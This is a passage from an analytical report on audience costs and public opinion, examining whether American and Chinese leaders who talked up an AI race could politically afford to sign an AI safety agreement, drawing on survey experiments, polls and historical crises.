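Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, tried to separate the reasons people disapprove of a president who threatens war and backs down. People might dislike the threat itself or the failure to carry it out, and Tomz's comparison between an empty threat and no threat combines the two. Kertzer and Brutger therefore added a scenario in which the president makes the threat and uses force. This helps to distinguish an inconsistency cost from what they call a belligerence cost, the loss of support for threatening force in the first place. They concluded that the usual experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the penalties vary considerably with the leader's constituency. *What is the mechanism underlying audience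 costs?* (2019) similarly criticizes the stories used in earlier surveys, and questions the evidence that voters punish empty threats because they damage the nation's reputation.

In the bargaining example, an inconsistency cost falls on a hawk who signs an agreement, so it adds to a or b. The hawk has already incurred any belligerence cost by the time the talks start, and refusing to sign doesn't undo it. If much of the 16 points in Tomz's experiment was disapproval of the threat itself, the inconsistency cost of a later reversal is smaller than that figure suggests.

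In Levy and colleagues' results, though, the president who threatened force and used it had about the same approval as the one who stayed out (53% and 51%). So their respondents as a group showed little sign of disliking threats. But an average like that can also occur when some people prefer the tough president and others prefer the cautious one. A leader whose supporters mostly belong to one of these groups would face different political consequences from a leader who needs both.

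Partisan loyalty did not appear to protect Donald Trump from audience costs in an experiment run during the presidential transition of 2016. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, by Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, reports the experiment, which varied whether the leader who backed down was Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Trump, and both groups accepted the justification that backing down was in America's interest. Trump hadn't yet taken office, so respondents had not seen him reverse himself as president. Americans have since seen him do so often, and they may have stopped caring or stopped treating his threats as commitments.

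By contrast, *Trade Rage* describes an experiment on trade disputes in which Americans disapproved of a president's tariff threat but generally supported backing down from it. Reversals like Trump's prompted the experiment. In December 2018 he postponed a tariff increase on Chinese goods, and by late February 2019 he had postponed it indefinitely. Respondents read about a president facing a trade deficit with China, Canada or an unnamed country. The president either threatened tariffs and backed down, threatened them and followed through, or never made a threat.

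A trade dispute is closer to AI policy than an invasion is. Disputes over chips and sanctions on AI companies are partly trade disputes, and some versions of the scenario named China as the rival. If people saw an AI agreement as the end of an expensive trade fight, the president who signed it might gain support. If they saw it as a concession to a military rival, a view hawkish speakers have an interest in encouraging, the experiments on invasions would be the better guide.

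### Whether the rival expects the punishment

Tomz and Levy's group studied the public in the country that makes the threat. Fearon's mechanism also requires the threatened country to know about the audience cost, because otherwise the cost doesn't make the threat more believable. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this with 1,404 Americans in October 2025. In its scenario, set in 2035, Country A objects to an American military base in a neighbouring rival state. Some respondents read that Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force, and others read that the leader made no threat. In both versions, the United States kept the base and Country A took no military action. Respondents then judged whether Country A's people would approve of their leader.

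Respondents expected approval to be 28.6 points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. The expected loss was 27.1 points when Country A was a democracy and 30.0 points when it was a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant. Before learning how the dispute ended, respondents also thought an attack was 21.8 points more likely if a democracy's leader had threatened one, and 23.7 points more likely if a dictatorship's leader had.

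Americans don't seem to assume that a dictator can change position without suffering politically at home. Experiments in China suggest that they are right, at least about military threats. An American who heard Xi Jinping publicly rule out limits on Chinese AI might therefore decide that he was stuck with that position and that talks were a waste of time. But if talks had begun and Xi then publicly reversed himself, Americans who thought the reversal was hurting him at home would have more reason to believe that he meant it.

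Takei and colleagues surveyed the general public rather than the officials who would advise a president. They defend this by citing an earlier study of what makes a country seem resolved, which found that its results from the American public largely held for members of the Israeli parliament. Nobody has shown that Chinese officials, whose judgement would matter at least as much, think this way about American politics.

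### The missing punishments in real crises

Survey respondents may react to an empty threat more strongly than voters do in real crises. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) looked for audience costs in crises after 1945 and found hardly any, even though it concentrated on the cases that looked most promising for the theory.

The Suez crisis of 1956 is their clearest example. Britain and France issued an ultimatum demanding that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along the Suez Canal, and Egypt refused. The British and French bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but they quickly stopped and withdrew when the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to credit. They had failed to carry out an explicit public threat.

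British voters did not punish the government for backing down over Suez in 1956. In September, before the ultimatum, 49% opposed issuing one and 34% supported it. In December, 53% said Britain had been right to accept the ceasefire, and 34% said the operation should have continued. Labour attacked the prime minister, Anthony Eden, for using force, but hardly anyone criticised him for failing to do what he had said he would. He resigned in January 1957, for health reasons according to Snyder and Borghard, and his party increased its majority at the next election.

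Voters did punish Jimmy Carter over the Iran hostage crisis, but Snyder and Borghard argue that they did so because they thought his policy was weak and incompetent, and that they would have been unhappy even if he had made no threats. In January 1980, 58% of Americans said Carter should have taken stronger action to end the crisis. He threatened military action to free the hostages in April, after the public had already turned against his caution.

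From such cases Snyder and Borghard draw four objections to the theory:

- Leaders rarely commit themselves without leaving an escape. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have.
- The public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches earlier statements. In none of the cases did a public with dovish views punish a leader for dropping a threat.
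- People care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat.
- Authoritarian governments on the receiving end don't reason about the other country's voters in the way the theory requires.

The second objection, if correct, could leave much more room for AI cooperation. If Snyder and Borghard are right about voters, a president who signs an agreement will lose the support of those who never wanted one, and the president's old speeches will add little to that loss. They allow an exception when the public was already hawkish and pushed its leader into making the threat. Even then, they say, it is hard to tell whether voters are punishing the bluff or the unpopular policy.

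The historian Marc Trachtenberg came to a similar conclusion in 2012. According to the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, Trachtenberg argues that democratic leaders can make it hard for themselves to back down but prefer not to, that their opponents ignore it when they do, and that other factors better explain how crises end. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, John F. Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on television, which should have made retreat very damaging for him politically, but Trachtenberg found that Nikita Khrushchev did not take American domestic politics seriously into account. Slantchev replies that part of this criticism is misdirected, because the theory doesn't say that only democracies can generate audience costs.

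The main defence against the historical evidence is that it may reflect a selection effect, which the political scientist Kenneth Schultz set out in 2001. Leaders who would be punished severely for backing down have good reason not to bluff. They make threats they are ready to carry out, and their rivals tend to give in. Historians will then see few leaders back down and be punished, however severe the punishment would be.

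Snyder and Borghard accept that selection matters but think the defence goes too far. Leaders do sometimes drop a threat, and then anyone can check what happened to them. Suez is hard to dismiss, because the threat was clear and voters had a chance to respond. But it is one case, and those voters had not wanted the ultimatum. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, are ambivalent about the theory but argue that tracing decisions through the historical record tests it much less effectively than Trachtenberg and others believe.

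Statistical models are another way around the problem. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco inferred each country's audience costs from its behavior in actual disputes, assuming that governments choose strategically. They found that a free press, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries all help determine these costs, and that higher costs would produce more peace worldwide because potential opponents would start fewer disputes. These estimates depend on the model being roughly right, but they are based on governments' real choices.

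Selection effects would distort the record on AI too. A president who expects to want a deal with Beijing has reason to avoid publicly ruling one out. A president who has already ruled one out, and fears punishment for reversing, may never propose it. Observers would see no broken promise and no punishment in either case, even though the second president's own words prevented an agreement.

### From military threats to talk of a race

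In nearly all of this research, a leader threatens a specific military action during a crisis. Snyder and Borghard note that the literature generally leaves out public commitments made well before a crisis. They also suspect that survey scenarios make a broken threat more noticeable than news coverage would. A respondent reads the threat and the retreat within a minute or so, whereas years may separate a speech about AI from an agreement.

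Most hawkish statements about AI are also much vaguer than a threat to send troops. Levy and colleagues suggest that their respondents punished backing out of a threat more harshly than breaking a promise to stay out, partly because the threat spelled out what would trigger action, so a broken threat was easy to recognize. They think people probably understood the promise as applying only "at this time". A slogan about winning the AI race is even easier to reinterpret, as Bessent showed when he credited America's lead for the talks.

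Vance's pledge in Paris to keep AI capabilities from adversaries is closer to what the researchers tested. But it named no country, product or deadline, so Trump's later move towards selling H200 chips to China was a less obvious breach than failing to send troops after an ultimatum.

A leader who has called China a tyranny but never ruled out an agreement breaks no promise by signing one. But if years of such rhetoric have persuaded voters that any agreement with Beijing is dangerous, the leader will still lose those voters' support. In Fearon's terms, this is a cost of the policy itself, separate from any penalty for inconsistency, but it still adds to a and b in the bargaining example. The experiments on broken threats can't measure this cost, because the president in them makes a single statement about a single crisis, and the respondents haven't heard years of rhetoric about the other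 country.

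## Whether voters and citizens would punish cooperation on AI

Opinion polls come closer to measuring that kind of loss, because pollsters can ask people whether they want cooperation. If Snyder and Borghard are right that voters care more about a policy than about a leader's consistency, these answers matter more than the experiments on broken threats. There are many polls of Americans about AI and far fewer of Chinese citizens, but researchers have tested how Chinese citizens react when their government talks tough and then does nothing.

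### How much Americans want to lead

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults how important it is "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence" (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). 43% said extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat, and 22% said not too or not at all. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% gave one of the top two answers, compared with 34% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. The age gap was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving one of those answers, compared with 26% of those under 30.

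*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the research institute RAND, probably found much the same level of support as Pew's survey, although its results look much stronger. In March and April 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults how important it was that the United States "be the world leader in AI development and use". On a scale from 0 to 10, 37% answered 10 and 72% answered 6 or more, which RAND called a "resounding yes" to the idea that America must win. But someone who thinks leadership is "somewhat important" could easily answer 6 or 7, and adding Pew's "somewhat" group to its top two gives 77%. A politician who took RAND's 72% for a bloc of voters determined to win whatever the consequences would be overestimating its size.

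RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China led the world in AI, and 72% again answered 6 or more. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but they were no more or less worried about China. RAND infers that the worry comes from how people see China generally. If so, voters' resistance to an AI agreement might depend more on the wider relationship with China than on the agreement's terms.

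Many voters would also doubt Bessent's claim that America's lead brought Beijing to the talks. Only 12% of Pew's respondents thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36% thought China was.

### What they would accept in an agreement

Many people who want America to lead would still let others share control. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) used the same RAND survey to examine whom people would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose another answer, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. The other options were the US government, private firms, a foreign government and no oversight.

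This is weaker support for a deal with Beijing than it may sound, because a partnership between government and business could be entirely American, and a multinational one could include only allies. But running the world's most powerful AI systems jointly would be far more ambitious than setting up an emergency hotline, so people who reject joint operation might well accept a hotline.

In Sargent and colleagues' statistical model, each extra point of worry about China raised respondents' odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14%, but made no significant difference to their odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Each extra point on how important they thought it was to monitor AI raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23%. So concern about AI seems to increase support for international oversight, and concern about China doesn't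 clearly reduce it.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes new ways of governing AI, asked more directly about trade-offs in an online survey of 2,036 people between 29 January and 4 February 2026. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 83% supported slowing the development of AGI until the risks were better understood. But only 47% supported international cooperation, and only 34% did if the United States would have to cede control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Asked to choose, 49% preferred international coordination on AGI and 41% preferred that the United States keep full control. Republicans were the only group that favoured national control.

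Fathom used several question formats, so these figures can only be compared roughly. But Fathom presumably hoped to find more support for international governance, which makes the fall to 34% easier to believe. Evidently, some people who want a slowdown are not prepared to give foreigners a say in it, which a verified slowdown would require.

Other polls set safety against speed or national advantage:

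- The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulating advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 69% preferred a focus on safety review and 19% a focus on AI's opportunities. International coordination on standards had 55% support and 26% opposition, but the question was about coordinating with allies.
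- Change Research, a polling company, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead. More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it.
- Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% wanted the government to keep safety and data security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% preferred speed.

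The Gallup result suggests that support for safety rules isn't just a product of how advocacy groups word their questions, since Gallup's partner had little reason to want that answer. But none of these three polls asked about an agreement with China. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats also supported export controls to keep AI away from adversaries. Someone could want strict rules at home and common standards with Britain and Japan, but still oppose any deal with China.

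The trade-off in the Change Research poll may also be harsher than the one a president would face. America could lose its lead if it adopted rules that China didn't. A verified slowdown would hold back Chinese developers too, and in March 2025 Change Research found majority support for slowing China's AI development. A president could therefore defend a mutual slowdown both to voters who want safety and to voters who want to restrain China, though it would be hard to convince the second group that China was complying.

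Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that relies less on the wording of a single question. In December 2025 they showed people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Each feature varied separately, so the researchers could estimate how much it affected people's choices.

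Across the seven countries, safety mattered about four times as much as either of the other features. The 2,012 American respondents clearly preferred safety to innovation but had no clear preference between national and international rules. The 2,036 Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and their slight preference for safety was not statistically significant. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain all preferred international rules. International regulation therefore has the least support in the two countries that would have to sign a US–China agreement. But because Americans had no clear preference, it isn't obvious that they would punish a president for signing one.

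### Whether one hawkish message changes minds

An older experiment suggests that a single hawkish message has little effect. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019 when the group was at the University of Oxford, describes how Americans responded to short news articles about an AI arms race. One article argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior security official. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. A third combined that warning with an appeal from Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people. A comparison group read no article.

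The article about staying ahead did little to change people's views. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. Respondents on the whole weakly agreed with that investment, and also weakly agreed that their country should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". People's views on military investment hardly predicted their views on cooperation (the correlation was −0.05).

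That is mildly good news for anyone who wants to negotiate after a long period of talk about winning the AI race. However, everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore tested only whether one more article changes minds, not whether the idea of a race does. Hearing about a race for years from trusted politicians could have a larger effect.

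### The missing experiment

Poll answers about AI may not predict votes, because answering a poll has no consequences for the respondent and candidates disagree about many other things. Someone who tells a pollster that America must not cede control over AI may still vote based on food prices. Someone who supports an agreement in a poll may also turn against it once rival politicians call it a surrender to China. In Fathom's survey, the prospect of ceding control reduced support for international cooperation by more than a quarter, even without attacks from politicians.

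None of these surveys describes a leader who changes position, either. They offer some evidence of how much the policy itself would hurt a leader politically, but they don't measure the extra penalty for having promised the opposite. No published experiment appears to measure this penalty for an AI agreement.

Researchers could adapt Tomz's design fairly easily. Two groups of respondents would read about a president who signed an AI agreement with China, but only one group would read that the president had promised never to do so. The difference in approval would measure how much respondents punish the reversal. A third group could read about a president who had only promised to "win the AI race", which would test whether voters think that slogan rules out such an agreement. Researchers could also vary the agreement, from a hotline to a verified slowdown.

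For now, the polls give some reason to expect that the policy part of the American leader's cost (*a* in the bargaining example) would be small for incident notification, which leaves all decisions to the United States. It could be large for a slowdown with foreign inspections, especially for a president who depends on Republican voters.

### Tough talk and inaction in China

Chinese leaders don't face competitive national elections, but their citizens also disapprove when the government makes a threat and drops it. Li and Chen repeated Tomz's invasion experiment with 3,261 Chinese adults in February and October 2014 (*Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, 2018). The table shows how many percentage points higher disapproval was when the government backed down than when it stayed out from the start.

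| What the government did before backing down | China | United States (Tomz) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened to use force | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed force | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force and suffered casualties | 13 | 32 |

After a verbal threat, the Chinese penalty was a little smaller than the American one. In China, most of the extra disapproval came from people who would otherwise have been neutral, and approval fell by only about 4 points, which was not statistically significant, whereas in the United States it fell by 12. Unlike the Americans, the Chinese respondents punished a retreat less after a show of force than after a verbal threat. Li and Chen suggest that the Chinese public gives its government some credit for the show of force.

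The respondents came from an online panel. They were younger and more urban than the population, and about nine in ten had a college degree. Members of the Chinese Communist Party punished backing down less than other respondents did (6.3 points compared with 11). This does not fit well with the theory that party insiders hold their leaders to public statements, although most party members have no say in foreign policy. Respondents said they would express disapproval through the media, social media and official channels. Li and Chen think leaders take online anger seriously because it can lead to street protests.

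Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe's *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019) reports two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical scenario and the other reminding respondents of selected recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of what Weiss and Dafoe call bluster, meaning vague threats that turn out to be empty, so the government could gain approval by talking tough even when it did nothing afterwards.

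Bluster is close to what earlier sections called a general posture, and an explicit threat is one kind of specific pledge. The finding therefore supports the suspicion that vague slogans commit a leader to little, at least in China. It also suggests that a government may benefit from bluster. In The China Project's *Making the world safe for autocracy*, Weiss described bluster as a way to "recover some of this public approval by talking tough".

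### How Beijing can back down

Chinese leaders also have ways to make restraint more popular. Weiss and Dafoe found that approval rose when the government justified holding back now as a route to success later, and when it emphasised China's history of injustice at the hands of foreign powers.

Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested similar methods in a 2015 survey experiment about a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan. Their results suggest that leaders could calm a belligerent public in four ways:

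- threatening economic sanctions instead of force
- appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country
- accepting mediation by the United Nations
- pointing out what a war would cost the economy

American military threats may have the opposite effect, making the Chinese public more hostile and a retreat harder. This is one way American words could raise the Chinese leader's cost of signing (b in the bargaining example), even if Chinese officials dismissed those words themselves. But a speech about AI dominance is very different from a military threat during a crisis, and nobody has tested whether the Chinese public reacts to both in the same way.

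Beijing may sometimes want to make it harder for itself to back down. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that a government can show resolve by allowing nationalist protests, because they are risky and hard to suppress once they have started. If the government then made concessions, the protesters might turn against it. Stopping protests early signals a willingness to compromise and keeps compromise possible. Weiss examined two crises with the United States. The Chinese government allowed protests after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and prevented them after a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Its handling of protesters affected what American officials believed about its resolve.

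Foreign observers differ in how seriously they take Chinese anger. In an 11-country survey experiment described in Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Vietnamese respondents tended to see online nationalism as a bluff but found street protests more credible. Australians were the most sceptical that Chinese public opinion mattered at all.

Experts may react differently from the public. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 international affairs experts about a hypothetical crisis. When the two governments handled the crisis privately, American experts were the most confident that China would back down. When public opinion was added to the scenario, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than those in six Indo-Pacific countries to conclude that China was more resolved than they had thought. Chinese publicity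 was also more likely to push experts towards a military response than towards compromise. Stirring up anger at home can therefore convince the US government that the Chinese government is serious without making the US government more willing to give way.

### From disputed islands to AI

Chinese officials have mostly spoken about AI in vague or conciliatory terms, and a safety agreement with Washington wouldn't clearly contradict either Li Qiang's offer in Shanghai or Xi's remarks to the Politburo. If Chinese citizens react to AI as they did to territorial disputes, the government could sign such an agreement without the disapproval it would face for making an explicit threat and not carrying it out. In that case, its complaints about "AI hegemonism" might even have won it some approval.

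Breaking a promise to cooperate can also increase public disapproval. In May 2015, Li and Chen ran another experiment with 2,114 people, using a scenario in which the United Nations wanted troops for a peacekeeping mission. Disapproval was 8.7 points higher when the Chinese government promised to take part and then never sent troops or withdrew them early than when it stayed out from the start. When the government kept its promise, disapproval was no higher than when it stayed out, even though the mission failed in every version. A specific public commitment to report serious AI incidents might constrain Beijing a little in the same way. Citizens would find it much harder to tell whether Beijing had gone back on its usual vague appeals for global cooperation.

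These experiments are about ten years old and concerned islands and peacekeeping, not AI. Chinese citizens may care less about an AI protocol than about territory, which would give the government more freedom. But they may see American chip restrictions as another foreign attempt to hold China down, and an agreement that left those restrictions in place as a humiliation. Weiss found in five Chinese surveys that attitudes on international security were more hawkish than dovish. Together with the preference for national regulation that Lundgren and Tallberg found, this suggests that it would be hard to persuade the Chinese public to accept foreign inspections of data centres, whatever the government had previously said about them.

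Beijing would also have to defend any agreement to its own citizens, and Americans could read what it said. In Weiss and Dafoe's experiments, appeals to future success and past injustice made restraint popular. A Chinese leader who told citizens that slowing down now would help China win later might gain approval at home, but would also give American opponents of the agreement a quotation to use against it in Congress.

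## How commentators and company heads can narrow a government's choices

Leaders face audience costs when they break their own promises. A president who contradicts Mark Zuckerberg or Leopold Aschenbrenner by signing an AI agreement with China has not broken one. But company heads and commentators can still make it harder for a government to choose cooperation. They influence which opinions advisers can safely hold, supply administrations with arguments and staff, and lobby for laws and budgets that outlast any speech. If officials adopt their language, opponents may also quote it back at them.

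### Career pressure on advisers

A president who wants an agreement needs people who will recommend one and work out its terms. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) investigated whether such people feel free to say what they think about China. In the summer and autumn of 2023, they emailed a survey to staff and associates of 102 American think tanks and similar organisations, and 495 people completed it. They also interviewed 55 foreign policy professionals. Their paper is a draft, and it covers China policy in general rather than AI.

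Most respondents disliked the Chinese government but didn't want a confrontation with it. About 86% had an unfavourable opinion of China. Among those who answered anonymously, only 3% wanted the president to declare a new cold war, about a third thought the United States must act quickly to contain China, and 78% wanted the two governments to cooperate on shared concerns.

In the survey, 21.8% of respondents said that they or their colleagues had experienced social pressure to express certain views on China policy. The question included colleagues, so the share who had felt pressure themselves may be smaller. Of the 75 people who described what had happened, 60 described pressure to be more hawkish. The least confrontational quarter of the sample reported pressure about twice as often (34%) as the most confrontational quarter (16%).

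To test whether pressure changes what people say, Cerny and Truex asked a random half of the sample to enter their names. Only the researchers would see the names, but giving one might still lead people to answer more as they would in public. The request had no clear effect across the whole sample. But among people who reported pressure, those asked for their names were more hawkish, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale. For example, they were more likely to call China an enemy and to say that American forces should defend Taiwan.

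That second result is shaky because Cerny and Truex had not planned the comparison in advance and only 108 people had reported pressure. They also asked about pressure after asking some respondents for their names, so the request for names could have affected who admitted to feeling pressure. Some people with more favourable views of China quit when asked for their names, which could by itself make the remaining group look more hawkish. Cerny and Truex argue that these departures instead make the effect look smaller than it is.

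The sample has problems too. Only 6.3% of the people contacted completed the survey, and people with a grievance about hawkish pressure may have been more willing to take part. About 73% of respondents leaned Democratic and 11% Republican. The general findings held up when Cerny and Truex adjusted for the politics of the Washington area, but that adjustment can't correct for any overrepresentation of people with a grievance. Both researchers are Democrats, and they disclose that others would probably regard their public views on China as less confrontational.

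The pressure described in the interviews sounds fairly mild. A few people described bosses who censored their work. More often, interviewees had noticed who was getting ahead in Washington, and those who hoped to serve in government chose their words more carefully than those who didn't. One thought that colleagues exaggerated their hawkishness by about two points out of ten. But the vast majority felt able to be themselves, and many rejected the word "groupthink". A few recalled that hawks had been marginalised when free trade with China was in fashion. If so, the pressure comes from whichever policy is dominant, and a president who visibly wanted an agreement might quickly weaken that pressure.

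Elected politicians who favour cooperation on AI can be attacked for it. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists and called for more cooperation, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which reports the episode, also quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks on how to succeed in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

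### Making the case in hawkish language

Sacks's advice is close to what Cerny and Truex call discourse mirroring, which means putting advice in the prevailing language of threat to make it more persuasive. Less hawkish interviewees did this more often than they hid or misstated their views. One interviewee would first assure officials that protecting national security came first, then explain where they disagreed. Others avoided the word "engagement", especially with members of Congress. The hawks Cerny and Truex interviewed did not describe softening their language to win over doves.

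An expert who wanted an AI incident hotline could present it as a way to protect America's lead. Jeannette Chu makes this kind of argument when she says talks would show Washington where China is vulnerable, though she may simply believe it rather than be using it as a tactic.

Mirroring hawkish rhetoric may well get a proposal approved, but it can make the next one harder. Everyone in the meeting hears another endorsement of the race, and people who would like more cooperation can't easily recognise each other. Cerny and Truex suspect that professionals therefore overestimate how hawkish their colleagues are, although they admit that this is difficult to prove. Mirroring also doesn't help with every proposal, since an official who accepts a hotline because it will help America win has been given no reason to accept a slowdown.

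### How the race story entered US policy

Researchers were writing about AI races before most politicians were. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published "Racing to the Precipice", which models competing development teams. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the danger that racing will loosen safety restraints. The phrase "arms race" soon appeared in the press. *Mainframes*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, lists an August 2017 *Wired* headline about superpowers and a "New Global Arms Race" and a similar *Wall Street Journal* headline from March 2018.

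In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer, an AI news publication, dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year and describes how companies used those fears. Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that his prepared notes also warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

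The story then reached government through official reports and the people who worked on them. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had studied risks to human survival at Oxford, worked at the commission. *Wired* later connected several officials, including Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, with the Biden administration's October 2022 export controls. These officials had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office.

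After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some of Biden's senior officials grew worried that AGI was close and that whichever country built it first would gain lasting dominance. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's top officials "came back to China". Transformer names Schmidt, CSET and RAND among those who appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. CSET and RAND both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder, so it has an interest in how this influence is described, although the disclosure does little for the foundation's image.

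Donald Trump's administration brought in different advisers but continued to describe AI as a race. One of them, Michael Kratsios, had been a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies AI data and services to the military. The day after the inauguration, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In its March 2025 advice on the coming AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. The finished plan had "Winning the Race" in its title and called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes.

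Congress did not give the companies everything they asked for. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Advertisements for the ban said "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to the legal website Lawfare, but the ban did not become law.

### Officials caught by their own words

Once officials have repeated the race story, critics can use it against them. Political scientists call this rhetorical entrapment. "Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms", a 2007 article by Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson, describes how it works. A speaker argues in front of an audience from a claim the opponent has already accepted in public. If the opponent has no reply that the audience would find acceptable, he must give in, even if he isn't persuaded.

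A critic might say to a president, "You told us that losing to China would be a disaster. This agreement slows us down, so you must reject it." The president could deny that there is a race, which would mean repudiating years of speeches, or he could accept the race but deny that the agreement will slow America down. Scott Bessent gave the second kind of reply when he said that America's lead had brought Beijing into talks. Entrapment fails when such a reply is available and the audience accepts it. It is easier to give a convincing reply of this kind when defending a hotline than when defending an agreement to slow AI development.

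Entrapment can also push governments towards cooperation. In "The Community Trap" (2001), Frank Schimmelfennig asked why the European Union agreed to admit the countries of central and eastern Europe when several members expected to lose from it. For decades, western European governments had said their project was open to all European democracies. When supporters of enlargement reminded them of this, the reluctant governments could not openly refuse without looking hypocritical. Supporters of AI safety talks could similarly quote the commitment that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made at Woodside in 2023. But they would need an audience that valued the commitment, and Biden's successor has shown little interest in keeping Biden's promises.

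Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) explains how a great power's whole ruling group can get trapped into expanding even after expansion has begun to make the country less safe. In Snyder's account, some groups gain a lot from an aggressive policy while everyone else shares the burden. None of these groups is strong enough to get its way alone, so they support one another's projects, and the country ends up with more enemies than any of them wanted. In Germany before 1914, for example, the navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, landowners wanted grain tariffs, and the army wanted plans for a quick offensive. Together these policies antagonised Britain, Russia and France.

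To win public support, groups that favor expansion spread myths about foreign threats and the safety that expansion would bring. Some leaders come to believe the myths themselves, while others can't back down because their followers believe them. Snyder called this blowback. Before the First World War, for example, German nationalist associations attacked their own government for timidity.

Snyder and Erica Borghard later found hardly any cases of voters punishing leaders for empty threats. That is compatible with Snyder's earlier finding, because a single threat in a crisis may commit a leader to very little, while a story that organised groups have repeated for years can limit what the leader's supporters will accept.

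Rendall and colleagues apply Snyder's argument to AI. They observe that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, and compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison is reasonable, but Snyder also thought that democracies were better at correcting such mistakes, because the people who suffer from them can vote. American technology companies also disagree with one another about China, as the fight over chip exports later showed.

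### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, an early paper on the subject, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that describing AI development as a race could help to start one. They distinguished the dangers of this narrative from those of an actual race, which would give developers an incentive to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. They wanted AI researchers to help find ways of describing the technology that would encourage collaboration.

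The argument is that the two countries' reactions form a loop. American officials who think China is racing hurry their own developers and try to hold China's back. Chinese officials notice and decide to race too. The Americans then treat China's response as proof that they were right.

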